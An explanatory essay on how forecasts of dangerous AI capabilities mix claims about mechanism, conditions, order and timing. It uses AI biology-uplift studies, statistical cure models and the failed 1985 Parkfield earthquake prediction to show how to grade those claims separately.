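# Should forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities separate what will happen from when?

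## What a forecast claims: mechanism, condition, order and date

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are predictions that AI systems will become able to help people cause mass harm, usually by a stated year. Governments and AI companies use them to decide how soon to build defences. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists representative examples of these capabilities: knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; skill at psychological manipulation; the ability to do AI research and development; and enough autonomy that people might lose control of the system.

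A typical forecast of dangerous AI capabilities, such as "by 2030 AI will help novices make biological weapons," makes several claims at once. It makes claims about how this would happen, what conditions it depends on, in what order the steps would occur, and when. These claims rest on different evidence, and one can be wrong while the others are right. Seismologists learned to separate such claims after their dated earthquake predictions failed, and AI forecasters could in principle do the same.

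### Four claims in one sentence

A *mechanism claim* is a statement of how and why an event would happen, with no date attached. In the example, the claim is roughly that making a pathogen takes specialist knowledge and the judgement to rescue experiments that go wrong, that most people who might want a weapon have neither, and that an AI system can supply both on request. This depends on the premise that novices are stopped by missing knowledge, rather than by poor manual skill or materials they cannot buy. If novices who got correct advice at every step still failed as often as novices without it, that would count against the claim, whether it happened in 2027 or 2045.

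A *conditional claim* states what follows if AI reaches a stated capability, or some other condition holds, whenever that is. For example, if an AI system can troubleshoot virology experiments as well as a working virologist, then novices who have it will complete laboratory work more often than novices with a search engine. This claim would be wrong only if the condition held and the consequence failed to appear. Until the condition holds, no one can show the forecaster wrong, which is a good reason to insist on conditions that other people can check. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for more forecasts built around conditional questions. They argue that an official who is given only a 20 percent chance of some event learns very little about whether any particular action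 would change that chance.

An *order claim* is a statement that one milestone comes before another, again without dates. The example implies one, since hardly anyone would issue the warning unless they thought the help would arrive before adequate safeguards against it. If the safeguards come first, that claim is wrong, even if the rest of the forecast is right. Sarma and colleagues also make an order claim when they warn that dangerous capabilities may come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Someone can believe this without having any idea when AGI will arrive.

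A *timing claim* gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for an event. A forecast that something will happen "by 2030" is wrong if the deadline passes without the event, and the forecaster should specify whether that deadline is the start or the end of 2030. A forecast of a 40 percent chance by the end of 2030 is harder to test, because no single outcome can refute it. A grader needs a large batch of such forecasts to check whether the events happen about 40 percent of the time.

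Grading the example forecast requires definitions of "novice", "help" and "biological weapon", and each can be defined in several ways. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) defined all three in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which tested whether AI improves non-experts' plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. They defined a novice in biology as someone who has passed at least one college course in a subject like microbiology but has not completed a degree in the field. A weapon had to be meant to cause 100 casualties or more. Help had to be a statistically significant improvement over what a novice could manage with public tools, and large enough to matter. Even with these definitions, the result depended on the metric. By one metric the model gave expert-level instruction in all four weapons domains,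 but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological one. Someone grading the example forecast on that study could call it already true under one reading of "help" and not yet true under another.

Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on how the capability is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a company can have a capability well before the public can use it, and that measurable effects on society may come later still. By their account, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

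### Right about the event, wrong about the date

The parts of a forecast are easiest to tell apart in a nontechnical example. Suppose an engineer inspects a footbridge and predicts that rust will bring it down by 2030. Four things might happen.

| What happens | Collapse through rust? | By 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Rusted cables snap in 2028 | Right | Right |
| Rusted cables snap in 2034 | Right | Wrong |
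| A barge knocks the bridge down in 2028, its cables still sound | Wrong | Right |
| The council replaces the bridge in 2050, its cables still sound | Wrong | Wrong |

If a barge knocks the bridge down before 2030, a grader who checks only whether it fell by then will give the engineer full marks. The town may then trust her rust inspections on its other bridges, even though the collision is no evidence that they are accurate. If the bridge is still standing in 2031, the same grader will mark her forecast wrong. If the town then stops listening to her, people may be on the bridge if rust brings it down in 2034.

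In 2031, with the bridge still standing, nobody can yet tell whether the engineer was early or wrong, and she has every incentive to say she was early. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the forecasts of political experts, found this excuse common enough to catalogue. CXO Advisory's summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment* lists "off on timing" among the defences experts use for their failed predictions, along with "close call" and "bad luck". If separating the event from the date only makes that excuse respectable, it makes forecasting worse. But if the forecaster has given enough numbers, we can work out how much a missed date should lower our confidence in the rest of the forecast.

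### The chance by a date, the chance of ever, and the hazard rate

Two probabilities matter here. One is the chance that the event has happened by some time *t*. The other is the chance that it ever happens. Anything that happens by 2030 also happens at some time, so the chance of "ever" is at least as high as the chance of "by *t*", whichever *t* one picks. The exact relation is:

chance by *t* = (chance of ever) × (chance by *t*, supposing it happens at all)

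Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that AI will someday help novices make biological weapons, and thinks that if it does, there is a 50 percent chance it will do so by the end of 2030. Her probability for 2030 is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. She is much surer of the event than of the date, which is neither inconsistent nor evasive. It would be incoherent to think the event more likely to happen by 2030 than to happen at all, for example by giving 60 percent to the first and 50 percent to the second.

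If 2030 passes without the event, her confidence that it will ever happen should drop from 90 percent to 45/55, or about 82 percent, because she had put 45 points on "later" and 10 on "never". Suppose a colleague also began at 90 percent but put 81 of those points on the years up to 2030. He would have 9 points left on "later" and 10 on "never", so his confidence should drop to 9/19, or about 47 percent. A forecaster who was "off on timing" should therefore also become less confident that the event will happen at all, and the drop should be larger the more probability they had put on the dates that have passed. A forecaster who never gave a spread of dates can't calculate how large the drop should be.

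Medical statisticians have long worked with the same split, because some patients relapse late and some never relapse at all. Sanyal (2026), in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, reviews the standard approach, in which one part of the model, the incidence, covers whether the event can occur, and the other, the latency, covers when it occurs if it can. The share of patients still free of the event at time *t* is then

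*S*(*t*) = *π* + (1 − *π*) × *S*ᵤ(*t*)

where *π* is the share who are cured and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of the uncured who are still waiting. As time passes *S*ᵤ falls to zero, and the whole curve, as *Approximate Bayesian inference for mixture cure models* (2018) makes explicit, levels off at the cured share. It is tempting to run this backwards and read a flat curve as proof of cure. Sanyal warns against it: a plateau alone cannot establish that the remaining patients are safe. To estimate the cured share properly, according to *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022), researchers need to follow patients well past the period in which events occur. A few quiet years prove little.

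Doctors can estimate from many patients, but the first AI system to make a novice dangerous will arrive only once. The closest equivalent AI researchers have to a group of patients is a set of training runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a study of when abilities appear as a model trains, separates runs that exhausted their budget before the ability appeared from runs in which something structural blocked it. The experimenters also blocked the ability on purpose in some runs, by removing training data or changing the model's architecture. They had good reason to think the ability would never appear in those runs, so they could measure how often a warning signal gave a false alarm. Forecasters can't create blocked cases like these in the outside world to test their own warning signals.

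The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Few people die at the age of 100, because few live that long, but anyone who reaches 100 has a high hazard rate. If an event has a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the chance that it has happened is 10 percent after one year, 41 percent after five, 65 percent after ten and over 99 percent after fifty. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate, however small, is therefore committed to the event happening eventually. Anyone who thinks it may never happen must think that the hazard rate falls toward zero in the long run. The drop from 90 to 82 percent above illustrates one reason it would, which is that the longer the event fails to happen, the more likely it is that it never will.

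### How researchers measure a capability

Checking any of these claims takes a measurement. The cheapest is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to a model and score against known answers or agreed criteria. They can rerun it on every new model and compare the scores. A raw score means little to most people, so researchers often give the same questions to human specialists. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Building a weapon takes physical work as well as correct answers, so the most direct test is a trial in which researchers give AI to some participants and withhold it from others.

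Two such trials had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

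Those results can test a version of the conditional claim that uses a benchmark as its condition: if AI outscores virologists on troubleshooting questions, novices who have it will finish laboratory work more often. The condition was met by early 2025, but the predicted increase did not appear in the summer of 2025. This is evidence against the claim as worded, even though the claim gives no date. The evidence is not very strong, because so few people finished in either group that the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in completion to a rate 2.6 times as high.

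The same trial supports the mechanism claim better than its headline numbers suggest. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the gene-cloning task, 60 people with AI requested materials, but only 29 of them used both the right DNA fragments and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Much of the failure may therefore have come from bad advice rather than poor lab technique. The 2026 models they tested no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so although the trial is a fair measurement of mid-2025 systems, it is a poor guide to what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

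### Whether to publish and grade the parts separately

Experts seem to agree least about dates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) forecasts that general-purpose AI will improve across many specialised domains by 2028–2030, but notes that experts disagree about how far and how soon. Dates are hard to forecast partly because abilities sometimes improve suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and a forecaster using a smooth curve of overall progress would have had trouble predicting when that would happen.

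There are three main approaches to whether forecasters should publish the mechanism, condition, order and date as separate claims and accept a separate grade for each. Some people predict the event but refuse to name a date. Others build the causes and the date into one model, as in the compute-based forecasts that Sarma and colleagues review, which use assumptions about hardware, spending and better algorithms to produce a range of arrival dates. A third group would replace dates with thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written safety policies of this kind, under which stronger safeguards take effect when a model shows a specified dangerous capability, whatever the year.

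## Earthquake predictions from recurrence intervals, and why they failed

In the 1980s, seismologists had a good account of why earthquakes happen, and they tried to predict when the next ones would come by averaging the intervals between past ones. Their best-known forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a moderate earthquake before 1993 at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, but the earthquake did not come until 2004.

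### From stored strain to a date

The Earth's outer shell consists of plates that slide past one another a few centimetres a year. Where two plates meet, friction can hold the fault between them still. The plates keep moving, so the rock on either side bends and stores energy. When the stress exceeds the fault's strength, the two sides slip, the rock springs back and the ground shakes. Harry Fielding Reid set out this account, called *elastic rebound*, after the California earthquake of 1906.

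Elastic rebound theory describes how earthquakes happen, which gives good reason to expect that a locked fault between moving plates will slip again but doesn't determine when. Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes*, accept that earthquakes release accumulated strain but reject the further idea that large ones recur at roughly regular intervals. They point out that Reid speculated in 1910 about predicting the times of earthquakes, but left this out when he published the theory under the name "elastic rebound" a year later.

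To get a date, a forecaster has to add assumptions. The same stretch of fault, or *segment*, must break each time and release about the same amount of strain. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, called such repeats *characteristic earthquakes*. They share a magnitude, location, rupture length and faulting mechanism, and in some cases a starting point and direction of rupture. The plates must also load the segment at a steady rate, the fault must fail at the same stress each time, and nothing else, such as a nearby earthquake, may add or remove much strain. If all of this holds, the earthquakes come at equal intervals. Bakun and Lindh assumed that each Parkfield earthquake moved the fault by 60 centimetres and that the plates stored enough strain for another 2.8 centimetres each year, which gives an interval of about 21 years.

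### The Parkfield prediction

Parkfield looked like the best place to try predicting an earthquake from recurrence intervals. Northwest of the town, the San Andreas fault creeps steadily, with only small earthquakes. To the southeast, it stays locked for long periods and breaks in very large earthquakes, most recently in 1857. Between these sections is a stuck patch about 25 kilometres long, which the creeping fault around it loads at a nearly constant rate.

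Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The intervals of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years have a mean of 21.8 years and a sample standard deviation, a measure of how far a single interval typically falls from the mean, of about 7.2 years. Bakun and Lindh used more exact dates and reported 21.9 ± 3.1 years. A forecast of the next earthquake needs the standard deviation of about 7.2 years, because the 3.1 years is the uncertainty in the average interval, roughly 7.2 divided by the square root of five.

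They then narrowed the forecast by explaining away the 1934 earthquake. The two odd intervals, 12 and 32 years, add up to 44, which is twice 22. So they supposed that the 1934 earthquake had come a decade early, perhaps because a magnitude 5.0 shock 55 hours beforehand had set it off, and that the 1966 earthquake had then arrived on schedule. They numbered the earthquakes from one to six, left out number five, and fitted a straight line to the rest:

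year = 1836.2 + 21.71 × (number of the earthquake)

The five remaining earthquakes all lie within a year and a half of that line. The line puts the seventh earthquake at the beginning of 1988, with a 95 percent range of 5.2 years either way, which led to the forecast of an earthquake before 1993. In the physical model behind the line, a trigger could make the fault fail early, but the fault had to fail once stress reached the limit, so an earthquake could not come late.

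Bakun and Lindh were fairly open about the weak points, though mostly in their endnotes. They called the significance of the 95 percent range "extremely limited" because the sample was small, and mentioned that another method gave only 67 percent. They also couldn't explain why a trigger had worked only in 1934, while a similar shock in 1975 had set off nothing.

Two expert panels endorsed the forecast anyway, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) and its California counterpart. The US Geological Survey (USGS), where both scientists worked, announced their decision in April 1985 in *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement*. The announcement put the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 at over 90 percent. It was the first earthquake prediction NEPEC had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons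 from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993). The USGS and the state of California each contributed a million dollars, and scientists installed more than 20 networks of instruments, partly in the hope of giving a warning up to three days ahead.

In October 1992 an earthquake of magnitude 4.7 struck near where the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had started. *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, a 1994 review by Roeloffs and Langbein, reports that the shock took the experiment to its highest alert level, and that the public was told of a 37 percent chance of the predicted earthquake within 72 hours. It was a false alarm, and the prediction window closed at the end of that year.

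The magnitude 6.0 earthquake finally came on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the previous one. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the instrument networks tracking strain, magnetic fields, well water and small earthquakes apparently recorded nothing statistically unusual beforehand. The patch of fault where the rupture began was probably less than 30 metres across.

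### Was only the date wrong?

The 2004 Parkfield earthquake matched the earlier ones in some respects but not in others, so Parkfield was not simply a correct prediction with the wrong date.

| Feature | Earlier earthquakes or 1985 forecast | 2004 earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Parkfield section of the fault | Same section |
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
| Direction of rupture | Northwest to southeast in 1922, 1934 and 1966 | Southeast to northwest |
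| Foreshock | About magnitude 5, 17 minutes before, in 1934 and 1966 | None |
| Date | Around 1988, and before 1993 | 2004 |

In *Comparison with the forecast*, the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN) judges the forecast more favourably, saying that it predicted the right section of fault and a similar magnitude but clearly failed on timing. Harris and Arrowsmith also find that the rupture stayed within the expected part of the fault.

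Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, give the forecast much less credit. They argue that the 2004 earthquake came late and differed in character from the predicted one, and that a simple null hypothesis, without any theory of characteristic earthquakes, would also have led people to expect it. They also say the prediction was so vague that an earthquake fitting its general description had a reasonable chance of happening by luck.

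The 2004 earthquake arguably still fits Bakun and Lindh's definition, which required a shared starting point and direction only "in some cases". That looseness is part of what makes the prediction hard to grade. And if a forecaster with no special theory would also have expected a magnitude 6 earthquake near Parkfield eventually, then getting the place and size right is weak evidence for the theory.

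The delay also counts against the model behind the predicted date. The 1985 model allowed for early earthquakes but ruled out late ones, and this one came nearly 17 years after the predicted date. Stress changes from a 1983 earthquake at nearby Coalinga may have delayed it, but only by a few years at most, according to Harris and Arrowsmith. So at least one of the model's claims about the fault was wrong: that stress builds steadily, that the fault breaks at a fixed level of stress, or that each earthquake releases the same amount of stress. The delay did not refute elastic rebound itself, only the specific mechanism that Bakun and Lindh had built on it to produce the date.

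### Measuring the strain instead of counting the years

A forecaster can try to compute a date without assuming equal intervals. In the *time-predictable model*, the fault fails whenever stress reaches a fixed limit, so a larger slip is followed by a longer wait. Jessica Murray, then a graduate student at Stanford, explained to Scientific American in 2002 that forecasters calculate the wait by dividing the strain that the last earthquake released by the rate at which strain builds up again. At the time, forecasts in California, Japan and New Zealand relied on this model.

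Parkfield's history already fitted the model badly. Bakun and Lindh inferred that the fault had slipped by similar amounts in 1922 and 1934, yet the next earthquake came 12 years after the first and 32 years after the second. Because of this mismatch, they devised their own version of the model, with an exception for early earthquakes.

Murray and Segall (2002), in *Testing time-predictable earthquake recurrence by direct measurement of strain accumulation and release*, tested the model on the wait since the 1966 earthquake, which had not yet ended. They used measurements of ground movement to compare the strain released in 1966 with the strain stored since. The fault had already regained the strain it released, but no earthquake had come. Uncertainty about the inputs cannot explain the model's failure. Roeloffs and Langbein describe one calculation with 40 centimetres of slip and 3.3 centimetres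 a year of loading, which gives a wait of 12 years and an earthquake in about 1978. Bakun and Lindh's figures give about 1987, and both dates had long passed by 2004.

Stein (2002), in *Parkfield's unfulfilled promise*, pointed out that Parkfield could still test a related model, *slip-predictability*, in which a longer wait leads to a larger earthquake. This model also failed when the earthquake came in 2004. After a 38-year wait, it had predicted much more slip than in 1966 and a magnitude well above 6.

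Murray and Langbein (2006) offer an explanation in *Slip on the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, California*: the fault seems to release only part of its stored strain in a moderate earthquake, so the next earthquake doesn't depend only on the strain built up since the last one. They also conclude that a fault can store enough strain for an earthquake without one starting. Paul Segall, Murray's co-author on the 2002 test, told people at the time to prepare because big earthquakes would happen again, but "we just don't know when," SpaceDaily reported.

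### Testing the idea around the Pacific

A single fault provides a test only every few decades, so a critic could call the failure at Parkfield bad luck. The broader *seismic gap hypothesis* holds that the danger on a stretch of fault is low just after a large earthquake and rises with time, so the places that have gone longest without one are the most likely to have the next. In 1979 the seismologist William McCann and colleagues applied it to 125 zones around the Pacific. They coloured the zones with the highest earthquake potential red, the next highest orange and the lowest green, and used three other categories for zones with incomplete histories or unusual geology.

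Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, checked the map against the more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above that had occurred in the ten years since, and rejected the hypothesis. Two defenders replied that the forecast concerned only earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above, so Rong and colleagues repeated the test with 20 years of data and both thresholds.

Of the 17 red zones, only four or five had an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, depending on the catalogue. About 48 percent of the orange and green zones had one. The map ranked the colours without giving probabilities, so the team had to choose them. If a red zone was one and a half times as likely to have an earthquake as an orange one, about 12 of the 17 should have had one, and the chance of five or fewer was roughly 3 in 10,000. With the 7.5 threshold, the corresponding chance was 2 percent, which is weaker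 evidence against the hypothesis.

Counting every earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, instead of just the first in each zone, showed that the red zones were significantly less active than the others. Anyone who had used the map to find safer places would have chosen the wrong ones. Rong and colleagues think clustering is part of the reason, since large earthquakes often follow soon after others nearby.

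In 1991 Stuart Nishenko published a more precise version, with a probability and a characteristic magnitude for each of about 100 zones. This left less room to argue afterwards about which earthquakes counted. Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, tested the first five years, and the forecast failed. Rong and colleagues later tested the first ten years. They added up the probabilities to get the expected number of zones with a characteristic earthquake, and simulated 100,000 earthquake records to see how much that number could vary by chance. Nishenko's forecast implied about 17.5 zones. A rival forecast, based on past earthquake rates and ignoring the time since the last earthquake, implied 3.3. The actual number was five, a difference that chance could easily explain under the rival forecast but not under Nishenko's.

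The team lowered each of Nishenko's magnitudes by half a unit, in case he had set them slightly too high. His forecast then passed the test on total numbers but still did worse than its rival at picking the zones. The rival also failed one of the tests at that setting, so doing better than Nishenko's forecast doesn't make it a correct description of earthquakes.

Some faults may well rupture at fairly regular intervals, even though these predictions failed. A common measure of regularity is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, which is 0 for a perfectly regular sequence and 1 for the random kind that a constant hazard rate produces. McGuire (2008) cites an analysis in which most sequences of large earthquakes where one plate dives beneath another scored below 0.25, while Parkfield scored about 0.37. Rubinstein et al. (2012) found that small repeating earthquakes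 follow neither the time-predictable nor the slip-predictable model, though earlier work had ruled out a constant hazard rate for most such sequences. However, researchers who study sequences because they look repetitive are likely to overestimate how common regularity is. In 2011 Jackson and Kagan, two of the gap hypothesis's most persistent critics, still called the idea that earthquakes release stored strain "virtually unassailable". In *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps* (2011) they said that simple versions of the gap theory were no longer tenable, and that nobody had yet stated the modified versions in a form that could be tested rigorously.

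### Mistakes that are not special to earthquakes

The Parkfield forecasters had five intervals, which Roeloffs and Langbein note are too few to show how the intervals are distributed. If the intervals follow a bell curve, a standard calculation that uses all five and allows for uncertainty in the estimated mean and spread gives a 95 percent range of about zero to 44 years for the next interval. The earthquake could therefore have come at any time up to 2010, and its arrival in 2004 was not surprising. The historical record was also uncertain, because central California has no instrumental earthquake records from before 1898. If two possible earthquakes in 1877 and 1908 belong in the series, the average interval falls from 22 years to 12.9.

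Bakun and Lindh also settled on their pattern after seeing the data. Their explanation for the 1934 earthquake was physically reasonable, but they needed it only because that earthquake didn't fit. Leaving the earthquake out removed the 12-year and 32-year intervals, which together account for 96 percent of the variance in the series. If something had disrupted the schedule once in five intervals, it could do so again, and the forecast range didn't allow for that. Harris and Arrowsmith also report Jackson and Kagan's suggestion that the sequence looked regular partly because researchers had decided in advance which magnitudes to count.

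Finally, the stated error was too narrow, because it covered only the scatter of the earthquakes around the line and assumed that the line was right. In *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), the panel that reviewed the forecast for NEPEC said that the original calculation should have included the chance that the model was wrong. If a forecaster in 1985 had given the model a 50 percent chance of being right, and the earthquake a one-in-three chance of arriving before 1993 if the model was wrong, the overall probability would have been about 64 percent instead of 95.

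The reviewers also complained that the narrow window had misled people into thinking the whole experiment had failed when the window closed. They recommended keeping the instruments running, because Parkfield was still the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake, whenever it came. The USGS did so, and when the earthquake came in 2004, the instruments recorded it better than any earthquake before it.

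## Earthquake hazard models that leave out the time since the last event

An engineer designing a hospital in an earthquake-prone area needs to know how hard the ground is likely to shake while the building stands. Seismologists can estimate this without predicting the date of the next earthquake. Their standard method, *probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, goes back to a 1968 paper by the engineer Allin Cornell. The method usually ignores how long ago each fault last broke.

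### From a list of faults to a yearly chance of strong shaking

The analyst begins by listing every known fault near the site that could produce an earthquake, then adds a background source to represent faults nobody has found yet.

The analyst then estimates a yearly rate of earthquakes for each source. If geologists have dated past earthquakes on a fault, the analyst can average the intervals between them. Otherwise, the analyst can use how fast the fault moves over the long run. A fault that moves 2 millimetres a year on average, and jumps 2 metres in each large earthquake, must have a large earthquake about every 1,000 years.

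The next step is to estimate the shaking. Distance and soil matter as well as magnitude, and even two similar earthquakes can shake the same site quite differently. So instead of one number, the analyst uses recordings of past earthquakes to estimate the chance that each possible earthquake would shake the site harder than some level *x*. Then everything goes into one sum:

yearly rate of shaking above *x* = sum over all earthquakes of (yearly rate of that earthquake) × (chance that it shakes the site harder than *x*)

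Suppose a town sits beside the 1,000-year fault, and a larger fault further away breaks every 200 years on average. Say 30 percent of earthquakes on the near fault, but only 2 percent of those on the far one, would shake the town with a peak acceleration above 40 percent of gravity. The yearly rate of such shaking is 0.001 × 0.3 + 0.005 × 0.02, or 0.0004, which is once in 2,500 years on average. Repeating the sum for other levels of shaking gives a curve that shows how rare each level is.

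### What "2 percent in 50 years" means

To get from a yearly rate to the chance over a building's lifetime, the standard method assumes a constant hazard rate. The chance of an earthquake this year is then the same whether the last one came a year ago or a thousand years ago. Seismologists call events that arrive in this way a *Poisson process*, and call a model built on it *time-independent*. If the mean interval between events is *M* years, the chance of at least one in the next *T* years is

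*P* = 1 − exp(−*T*/*M*)

For the town, with *M* = 2,500 and *T* = 50, this comes to 1.98 percent. Building codes fix the chance at 2 percent in 50 years and solve the formula for the interval, which is −50 / ln(0.98), or about 2,475 years. Engineers call this interval the *return period*. A 10 percent chance in 50 years corresponds to a return period of about 475 years.

A return period is an average interval, not a schedule. Under a constant rate, the chance that shaking exceeds the 2,475-year level at least once in 2,475 years is only 63 percent, and it could do so twice in a decade. Estimating the return period doesn't require 2,475 years of records from the town. The figure is long because it combines the interval between earthquakes, which geologists can estimate, with the small chance that any one earthquake shakes the site that hard.

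Wong and Thomas (2020), in *Implementing Time-Dependent Seismic Hazard in Seismic Design and Building Codes*, describe how this figure enters US building design. The US Geological Survey (USGS) maps the shaking that has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. It works with two engineering bodies to turn those maps into design maps, which include an adjustment for risk and, in some areas, a cap on the mapped value. The American Society of Civil Engineers publishes the design maps in its standard for building loads, and the International Building Code adopts them. Engineers multiply the mapped shaking by two-thirds to get the level they design for.

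A constant earthquake rate suits building codes because nobody knows when a building will be constructed or demolished. The code has to work for any 50-year period, including one that starts decades from now.

### Putting the elapsed time back in

A *renewal model* restarts the clock after each earthquake. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that an interval lasts *t* years or less. If *t* years have already passed without an earthquake, the chance of one in the next *T* years is

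[*F*(*t* + *T*) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)]

The numerator is the probability that the interval ends inside the window. The denominator is the probability that it lasted this long, and dividing by it excludes intervals that would already have ended. If the rate is constant, *F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/*M*), so *t* cancels and the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−*T*/*M*). The time-independent model is therefore the special case in which knowing the elapsed time doesn't change the probability.

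For any other case the forecaster must choose a shape for *F*. A common choice is the *Brownian passage time* distribution. It assumes that strain on the fault builds at a steady average rate, with random ups and downs from small or nearby earthquakes. The fault breaks when strain reaches a fixed limit, then starts again from the bottom. The probability density of an interval of length *t* is

*f*(*t*) = √[*μ* / (2π*α*²*t*³)] × exp[−(*t* − *μ*)² / (2*μα*²*t*)]

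where *μ* is the mean interval and *α* is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The hazard rate starts near zero just after an earthquake and climbs as strain returns. After a long wait it settles towards 1/(2*μα*²) a year, whereas with a bell curve it would go on climbing forever.

### Parkfield under four models

The failed forecast at Parkfield, California, shows how much a forecast can depend on whether the model includes the time since the last earthquake. At the start of 1985, 18.5 years had passed since the last earthquake there, and the five known intervals between earthquakes averaged 21.8 years. The table gives the chance each model would have assigned to an earthquake from 1985 through 1993, and the chance it gives to an interval as long as the one that ended in 2004.

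| Model | Earthquake in 1985–1993 | Interval of 38 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 3 years | 97% | Less than one in 10 million |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 7.2 years | 68% | 1% |
| Brownian passage time, *α* = 0.33 | 70% | 3% |
| Constant rate | 34% | 17% |

The second row assumes that intervals follow a normal distribution with mean 21.8 years and standard deviation 7.2, which puts 32.3 percent of them below 18.5 years and 78.6 percent below 27.5. If an interval has already lasted 18.5 years, the chance that it ends by 27.5 years is (0.786 − 0.323) / (1 − 0.323), or 68 percent.

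No earthquake came in those nine years. The chance of that outcome was about 3 percent under the model with the 3-year spread, about 32 percent under the one with the 7.2-year spread, and 66 percent under the constant rate. Widening the spread to match the data made the outcome about ten times as likely, and dropping the elapsed time only doubled the probability again, so counting the years since 1966 was a smaller mistake than using too narrow a spread.

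The constant rate did best here, but it describes the fault poorly. It implies that the standard deviation of the intervals is about equal to their mean, whereas the standard deviation of Parkfield's six intervals, including the long one, is less than 40 percent of their mean. The table's 1 percent for the renewal model is also too low, because it treats a mean and spread estimated from five intervals as exact. Allowing for that uncertainty raises it to about 5 percent. A forecaster could reasonably believe that Parkfield is fairly regular and still prefer the constant rate, since five intervals are too few to show how regular it is.

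### A rate is still a claim about when

Seismologists who use a constant-rate model still forecast timing, because the model gives a probability of an earthquake in any period. For Parkfield, it gives 34 percent for nine years and 90 percent for fifty. Such forecasts can fail. If a constant-rate map implies that 20 zones will have large earthquakes in a decade and only three do, something is wrong with the map. But the model gives no reason to expect the earthquake around one year rather than another.

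The earthquake rate comes from measurements. Geologists can estimate it from the dates of past earthquakes on a fault, which they find in written records or by digging trenches across the fault and dating layers of disturbed soil. They can also estimate it from the fault's long-run slip, even if the fault has not broken in recorded history.

These measurements can be wrong too. If the two disputed earthquakes of 1877 and 1908 belong in the Parkfield series, the 109 years from 1857 to 1966 contain seven intervals instead of five, and the constant-rate forecast for 1985 through 1993 rises from 34 to about 44 percent. But a seismologist can say what the rate depends on and what evidence would change it. Using the same formula for something that has never happened, such as AI first acquiring some dangerous capability, requires another source for *M*.

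### Should national maps count the years?

The USGS has kept the time since the last earthquake out of its national maps, including the *2023 50-State Long-term National Seismic Hazard Model*, which informs building codes, insurance rates and public policy. The practical argument is that a constant-rate model needs only the average time between earthquakes. A renewal model also needs the date of the last earthquake and a measure of how regularly the fault ruptures, and nobody has either for most faults.

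Field, Milner and Luco (2022), in *The seismic hazard implications of declustering and poisson assumptions*, used 500,000 years of simulated California earthquakes to measure the error caused by the Poisson assumption. The simulation included realistic clusters, such as aftershocks, which a Poisson process cannot produce. Treating every earthquake as part of a Poisson process overestimated the level of shaking that has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years by 3 to 12 percent on average. Real earthquakes cluster and leave long quiet stretches, so scattering the same number at random leaves fewer 50-year periods without strong shaking. The USGS has usually removed aftershocks first so that the remaining earthquakes fit the Poisson assumption better, but this gave values about 4 percent too low. Field and colleagues would rather keep the aftershocks and accept the slight overestimate.

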